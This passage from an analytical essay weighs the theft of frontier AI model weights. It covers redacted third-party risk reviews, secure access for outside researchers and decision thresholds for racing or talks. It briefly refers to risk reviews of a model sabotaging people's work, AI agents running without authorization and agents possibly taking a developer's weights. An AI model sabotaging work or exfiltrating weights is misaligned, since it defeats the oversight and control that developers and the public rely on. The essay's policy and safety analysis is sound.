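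Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

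Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment where it matters most. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the same data differently, but they cannot check METR's interpretation.

The review did reveal a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report that the public would otherwise have missed. Brinsa reports that the public version ruled out a speedup from AI of more than a factor of two, while the private version called this "plausible", although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

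Anthropic had hidden much less a year earlier. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the danger that Claude might sabotage people's work. METR compared the report's full and public versions and judged the redactions by their scope, their justification, how they balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and the company. It found the redactions fairly small and reasonable on balance. They included information about how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed across generations. When METR recommended that the public version summarize some of the missing information about model differences, Anthropic added some details.

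Early in 2026, METR also studied the risk of AI agents running without authorization at four developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the developers redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions in November may have been heavier because a study of what speeds up research has to use information that would help a competitor speed up its own, which is less true of a study of sabotage. They don't necessarily mean that Anthropic has become more secretive.

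Presuming that a rival has stolen Claude's weights gives Anthropic little reason to publish its forecasts or its records of which experiments worked. The weights don't contain this information, so the rival would learn something new if Anthropic published it. If the rival had also copied internal documents, withholding them from the public would do little to slow that rival but would still keep them from other competitors.

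Other bodies could check the evidence without making it public. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government body with technical staff could read the evidence and tell the public whether METR's conclusions were reasonable, but it would be another target for spies.

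### Can researchers work without a copy?

Researchers can do most of this work on open-weight models without asking anyone for permission. They can record activations, retrain the model and publish the whole experiment so others can repeat it. Methods developed this way should carry over to private models better than findings do. A tool for tracing activations may work on any model with a similar architecture, but finding a dangerous tendency in Kimi doesn't show that Claude has it too.

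The best open-weight models are also some months behind, so researchers can't use them to study behavior that has appeared only in the newest private models, or to answer the questions Apollo and METR are asking about particular training runs at OpenAI. A developer could help by repeating a few outside experiments on its private models and publishing whether the results held up. Researchers would then learn how far to trust other results from open-weight models, without needing the private weights.

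An interface that exposes a model's internals would let outsiders experiment on the private model. The developer would run the model on its own servers, and researchers would send instructions to record certain activations, change them or fine-tune the model. Staff could use the same interface, which can save time if the developer maintains one good system instead of making every team build its own. But anyone who could download unlimited activations might learn a lot about the model's design, and anyone who collected enough of its answers could distill it into a model of their own. The developer would have to limit how much data each user can extract and watch for unusual patterns of use.

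Some work requires more freedom than an interface allows. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that AI companies adopt the secure rooms that governments use for secret documents. An auditor would use a locked-down laptop that only displays work running on a remote machine. Software would monitor for suspicious activity and could lock the laptop remotely. The post also suggests that such rooms could give academics access to frontier models, if someone provided the computing power. Researchers would have to travel to a room and wait for a place, so these rooms would suit planned audits better than quick experiments.

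An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's operator and can prove which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first time benchmark developers used an enclave to test a frontier-class private model. They never received the weights, and the model's developer never saw the test questions, so it could not train the model to answer them.

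According to *Double Blind Evals*, the extra computing that encryption requires is no longer the main obstacle. But frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, and evaluating them will require secure clusters of many machines, which the project has yet to build. Its enclave also shuts down if a model tries to change its own weights. This is useful during a test, but fine-tuning experiments change the weights on purpose, so they would probably need a different design. Enclaves are therefore closer to working for tests than for the research that most needs white-box access.

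### Does access still matter after a theft?

Someone who assumes a rival has the model might conclude that keeping safety researchers away from it protects very little. The rival's staff could already inspect every activation, while academics trying to make the model safer could only send it prompts. Research on that model would also be especially useful, because any fault researchers found would probably be in the stolen copy too.

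This argument is sound for the stolen checkpoint and the rival that stole it, but presuming theft lowers only part of the estimated risk. Suppose wider access would add two percentage points to the chance that a rival without the model gets it. If the developer thinks there is a 47% chance that the rival already has it, the added risk from that rival falls to about one point. The added risk from criminals and other states doesn't fall at all. The somewhat lower total could be enough to justify access through an interface or in a secure room, but it can't justify sending copies to dozens of universities.

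A security chief might conclude the opposite, that every new way to access the current model will also help someone steal the next one. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, and it spent more on security afterwards.

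How much danger an evaluator adds depends on what kind of access it has. Suppose a developer has a 10% yearly chance of losing its weights. If five evaluators each held a copy and each had a 5% chance of losing it, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 30%.

If they worked on the developer's own machines instead, and each added only a 0.2% chance, the total would be about 11%. The security chief is right to refuse to hand out copies. Refusing all access would lower the company's risk by about one percentage point, but it would also prevent all outside checks that can't be done through queries.

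Evaluators could also leak methods. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could reveal one company's ideas to the other even if they had no access to the weights. OpenAI's rules require its assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in their own organization's competitive decisions. Such rules work best for a small number of professional auditors and would be harder to apply to academics, who often go on to work for AI companies.

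A developer could therefore give many vetted researchers deep access to the checkpoint it presumes stolen, and let only a few on-site evaluators examine its newest models. The researchers would use an interface on separate servers, so a break-in through it would expose a model the rival may already have. The on-site evaluators would still need access early in training, because the company might use the newest models for months before the wider group could study them.

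## Which mistake costs more, presuming theft or presuming secrecy?

Which mistake is worse depends on what the developer does as a result. If it opens a checkpoint to many researchers because it wrongly presumes theft, it takes an unnecessary risk. Keeping the checkpoint locked away when a rival already has it holds back safety research for little benefit. Presuming theft can be sensible when writing a safety plan, but it can be foolish when deciding whether to race.

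### The four cases

| Case | What a developer loses | What a government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, and it presumes theft | The stolen model's secrecy, plus the cost of responding | Part of the country's lead, plus the cost of responding |
| Theft, but it presumes secrecy | The same secrecy, the safety work it had planned to do during its lead, and perhaps its next model | The same part of the lead, plus the damage from military and diplomatic plans that rely on it |
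| No theft, but it presumes theft | Research time, money or safety testing that it gave up for nothing | Good relations with a rival it has alarmed, or concessions it didn't need to make |
| No theft, and it presumes secrecy | Only the cost of ordinary security | Only the cost of ordinary security |

A developer's losses from theft are largely commercial. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, points out that for many companies the trained model is the entire product, and that a competitor with a copy could sell access to it at almost no extra cost. A government also has to consider national security. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models could strengthen China's military as well as its economy.

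If the model has been stolen, it is no longer secret, whatever anyone presumes, so that loss should not affect the choice. Only losses that the developer or government can still change matter, and these differ from one measure to another.

### A rule for one measure

Let *p* be the probability that a theft has happened. Suppose that a measure costs *F* if there was no theft (a false alarm) and saves *M* if there was one, after subtracting the measure's own cost. Taking the measure then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *pM*. The measure is worth taking if

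*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, so *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied it to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *F* gives the formula for the rule used here.

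A developer might stop relying on its lead when it plans its safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by how much time they need. Plan B needs one to three years, which the US government would have to secure. In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. If a theft has wiped out that lead, a company following Plan C would have no time to spend. It could guard against this by doing more of the safety work before it builds a dangerous model.

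If the company presumes theft and its lead turns out to be real, it has done some work sooner than it had to, and might lose 1 unit. If the lead is gone, the company has avoided reaching the most dangerous stage unprepared, and might gain 9 units. With these values, presuming theft is the better choice when the probability that the lead is gone is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

Racing harder has a much higher threshold. If there was no theft, the developer has cut its safety tests and perhaps provoked a rival, which might mean a loss of 6 units. If there was a theft, racing might win back enough of the lead for a net gain of 4 units. With these numbers, racing is worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

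All these numbers are illustrative, but they show how the same probability of theft can support one response and not another. At the 47% probability in the earlier examples, the developer should stop relying on its lead, because its expected loss is 0.53 units if it stops and 4.23 if it doesn't. But it should not race, because its expected loss is 3.18 units if it races and 1.88 if it holds back.

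### When no probability is high enough

The case for racing requires *M* to be positive, so that racing helps if there really was a theft. Suppose instead that racing does 2 units of harm after a theft and 6 units without one. Its expected benefit is

−2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 6,

which is negative at every probability and still −2 when the developer is certain of the theft. The formula for the threshold gives 6/(6 − 2), or 150%, which no probability can reach. If racing after a theft did even more harm than racing without one, the formula would give a negative number, which someone might misread as a reason always to race. So it is safer to check the sign of *M* before using the formula.

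Racing after a theft could do harm if the thief depends on the victim for its progress, because racing would speed up both sides, as in the earlier example of a theft every six months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a summary of a draft plan for AI companies, considers a world in which American companies coordinate well but have poor security, and China advances mostly by using leaked models and methods. In that world, slowing down early is "basically free", and American companies might match China's default pace to gain more time for safety work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely relies on American progress.

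If the rival stole one model and has few chips, racing is more likely to help. Someone who wants to race because of a theft therefore needs to know both whether the rival has stolen anything and how much it relies on stealing.

### Comparing the measures

Presuming theft isn't a single choice, since each measure has its own threshold. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | Can it be undone? | Does it help if there was no theft? | How likely must a theft be? |
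|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | Only partly | Usually not | Very likely, and even certainty may not be enough |
| Opening talks about future models | Mostly | Yes, if the rival would have caught up anyway | A modest chance may be enough |
| Publishing general safety methods | No | Yes, for anyone with a similar model | No theft is needed if the method adds little capability |
| Tightening access to weights | Yes | Yes, because the current model is still worth protecting | No theft is needed for cheap measures |
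| Paying for better detection | Yes | Yes, because silence becomes more informative | It depends on the decision the developer faces |

Whether a measure can be undone matters most when better evidence is on the way. Suppose a measure would do 4 units of harm over a year if there was no theft and prevent 4 if there was, with both amounts building up evenly. The threshold for taking it is a 50% probability of theft. Suppose also that an investigation will settle the question after three months. If the developer can undo the measure, acting now and waiting each risk 1 unit of harm, so the threshold is still 50%. If it can't, acting now risks all 4 units and waiting still risks only 1, so the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

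A developer that sprints can slow down later, but it can't take back a model it released too early, and its rival will remember that it raced. A government that had started a national project would find it even harder to reverse course. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that an American project to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide would carry a high risk of both war and loss of control. The questions they want researchers to answer first include how to measure the American lead and how the people running the project could recognize that their strategy had become too dangerous. Both are harder to answer if nobody knows what the rival has stolen. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor an international halt, so they are not neutral about such a project.

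Talks are easier to reverse, because a government can withdraw an offer that the other side hasn't accepted. They may also do little harm if there was no theft, since rivals are already only months behind. Anthropic expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help American efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. If it is right, a government has some reason to build a lead before negotiating. But if theft has already erased the lead, waiting for it delays talks by months without any benefit.

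A developer can't take back a safety method after publishing it, so the developer should decide whether to publish as if everyone will have the method. General tests can still easily meet that standard, but a list of one model's faults may not.

Tightening access protects later models whether or not somebody has stolen the current one, and some of this protection takes little extra effort. RAND notes that the measures for protecting research methods at its lower security levels closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. A developer would need a much stronger reason to adopt rules that slow research by 10%.

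### What is better detection worth?

A developer can also pay to find out more before it decides. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works out when a doctor should order a test instead of treating a patient, or sending them home, without one. Suppose that a search of the developer's systems raises an alarm with probability *s* if there was a theft and *a* if there wasn't, and that it costs *T*. The search is worth paying for if *p* lies between

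(*aF* + *T*) / (*sM* + *aF*) and ((1 − *a*)*F* − *T*) / ((1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *a*)*F*).

Below this range, the search isn't worthwhile because it is too unlikely to find anything, and above it, the developer does better to take the measure without searching first.

Take a search that finds half of all thefts, raises a false alarm 10% of the time and costs 0.2 units.

| Decision | Don't act or search | Search first | Act without searching |
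|---|---|---|---|
| Stop relying on a lead | Below 6.5% | 6.5% to 13% | Above 13% |
| Race harder | Below 31% | 31% to 70% | Above 70% |

At 47%, the developer should search before it decides whether to race. An alarm would raise its estimate to 82%, which is above the 60% threshold, and silence would lower it to 33%. Without the search it would hold back and expect to lose 1.88 units. If it races only after an alarm, it expects to lose

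0.47 × 0.5 × 4 + 0.53 × 0.1 × 6 ≈ 1.26 units.

So the search is worth up to about 0.62 units, three times what it takes to run. But the developer has no reason to wait for the result before it stops relying on its lead, because even a 33% chance of theft is far above the 10% that would justify that step. If racing would do harm whether or not there was a theft, the search can't improve the decision about whether to race either, though it might still reveal the weakness that let a thief in.

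Developers can improve detection by telling each other about attacks, so that one company's discovery prompts others to look for the same intruder. *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among its priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors own part of a security company that would profit from several of the other priorities, but not obviously from this one. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a policy framework that counts unauthorized copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A shared definition like this would make reports from different companies easier to compare.

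### Can anyone trust the numbers?

People disagree widely about the probability of theft. Edouard Harris, who later co-wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*, told The Washington Times (2024) that what America was developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critically important intellectual property. The article relied on Harris's report, so the two claims aren't independent. Neither is specifically about model weights.

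Much lower estimates are just as easy to misread. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents in July's Hugging Face incident had taken any of OpenAI's weights. That is the chance of confirming one particular theft, so we can infer little from it about thefts that nobody notices. At a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that many laboratories were vulnerable to this kind of "undetected compromise".

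The losses are also guesses, but a developer can check how much the guesses matter. If *F* and *M* could each be half or double the figures above, the threshold for no longer relying on a lead could be anywhere from 3% to 31%, so a developer at 47% should stop relying on one in every case. The threshold for racing could be anywhere from 27% to 86%, so at 47% the answer depends on which guess is right. The method is therefore more useful for finding measures that are safe to take than for deciding whether to race.

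Extreme losses are a more serious problem. If a government counts a Chinese victory as a loss of a million units and assumes that racing would prevent it, the threshold for racing falls to 0.0006%, and almost any suspicion of theft would justify a race. But racing could also cause a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival gaining a decisive advantage, a possibility they leave out of their payoff tables.

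A fairer calculation includes the risk of disaster on both sides. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point if there was a theft and raises it by two points if there wasn't. If a disaster counts as a million units, *M* is 10,000 and *F* is 20,000, so the threshold is 67%. If racing instead lowered the chance by two points after a theft and raised it by one point otherwise, the threshold would be 33%. The size of the disaster no longer affects the threshold, but the threshold now depends on differences of one percentage point that nobody can estimate reliably.

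### Companies and governments count differently

Suppose top-level security would do a company 3 units of harm by slowing its research if there was no theft, and prevent 3 units of harm if there was. The company would then adopt the security only if it put the chance of theft above 50%, so at 47% it would decide against it. A government that also counts the military damage might put the harm prevented at 12 units, which lowers its threshold to 20%. At 47% it would favor the security, so the two can disagree even if both reason correctly from the same evidence.

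This is a problem because state-proof security is expensive. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment, which a company has too little incentive to make. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends public investment in protection that companies can't justify commercially. In the example, a subsidy of 1 unit would cut the company's *F* from 3 to 2. Even if *M* stayed the same, the company's threshold would fall to 40%, and it would choose the security in its own interest.

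People who agree on the facts may still weigh the two mistakes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for patients who mind the harms of treatment more, or less, than the harms of the disease. Likewise, a chief executive who would lose the job over a public false alarm, but not over an undiscovered theft, might count *F* double. That would raise the threshold for no longer relying on a lead from 10% to 18%.

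### The rival reacts

A developer's decision to race can change what its rival does next, and may even provoke the theft the developer feared, whereas a doctor's decision to treat a patient doesn't change whether the patient was ill. If a race over a false alarm has a 50% chance of provoking the rival to race too, which would add 8 units of harm, *F* rises from 6 to 10 and the threshold rises from 60% to 71%. The rival's response to an offer of talks can also raise or lower the threshold for offering them.

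Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which happens when an outcome is part of the definition of the disease. A developer would make this mistake if it treated a rival's catching up as proof of theft and also counted it as a loss from theft. Because rivals can catch up without stealing, the developer would overestimate both the probability of theft and the losses it could prevent. It can avoid this by defining theft narrowly, as copying the model's weights.

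### Should a developer just plan for the worst?

Since nobody knows how likely it is that the model was stolen, a developer might prefer to assume it was and plan accordingly. The best reason is that a good plan shouldn't depend on a single hopeful assumption, and an intelligence service will look for the assumption that is wrong. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends plans with several parts, each of which works even if the conditions for the others fail. If a plan needs three independent conditions that are each 80% likely, it has a 51% chance of working. If any one of the three is enough, the chance is 99%. The benefit is smaller in practice because one theft could defeat several parts at once, such as a pause that depends on a lead and a safeguard that depends on secrecy.

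Presuming theft can also remove an excuse for neglecting safety and security. Harris made his remark about routine theft in reply to people who said America couldn't take time for either because China would catch up. "The reality is we have no margin," he said, so neglecting them didn't protect a lead.

The trouble is that planning as if the theft were certain means setting *p* to 100%, which justifies every measure that would help after a theft, however much harm it would do otherwise. With the earlier numbers, it justifies racing. If the true probability were 5%, a developer that raced would be worse off on average by

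0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.5 units.

A false alarm that starts a war could be worse than a theft that goes unnoticed, and someone who plans only for theft ignores that risk.

A more careful way to plan for the worst is to compare the two mistakes and avoid the larger one, much as Stimson did when he weighed the risk of trusting the Soviets against the risk of embittering them. The developer then takes a measure whenever *M* is greater than *F*, just as it would if it assumed a 50% chance of theft. It would stop relying on its lead, because it would lose at most 1 unit if that were a mistake, compared with 9 if it mistakenly kept relying on it. It wouldn't race, because it would lose 6 units by racing mistakenly and 4 by holding back mistakenly. This method doesn't require an estimate of the probability of theft, but it also doesn't use any evidence the developer has, so a developer with good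 detection would do better to use the threshold.
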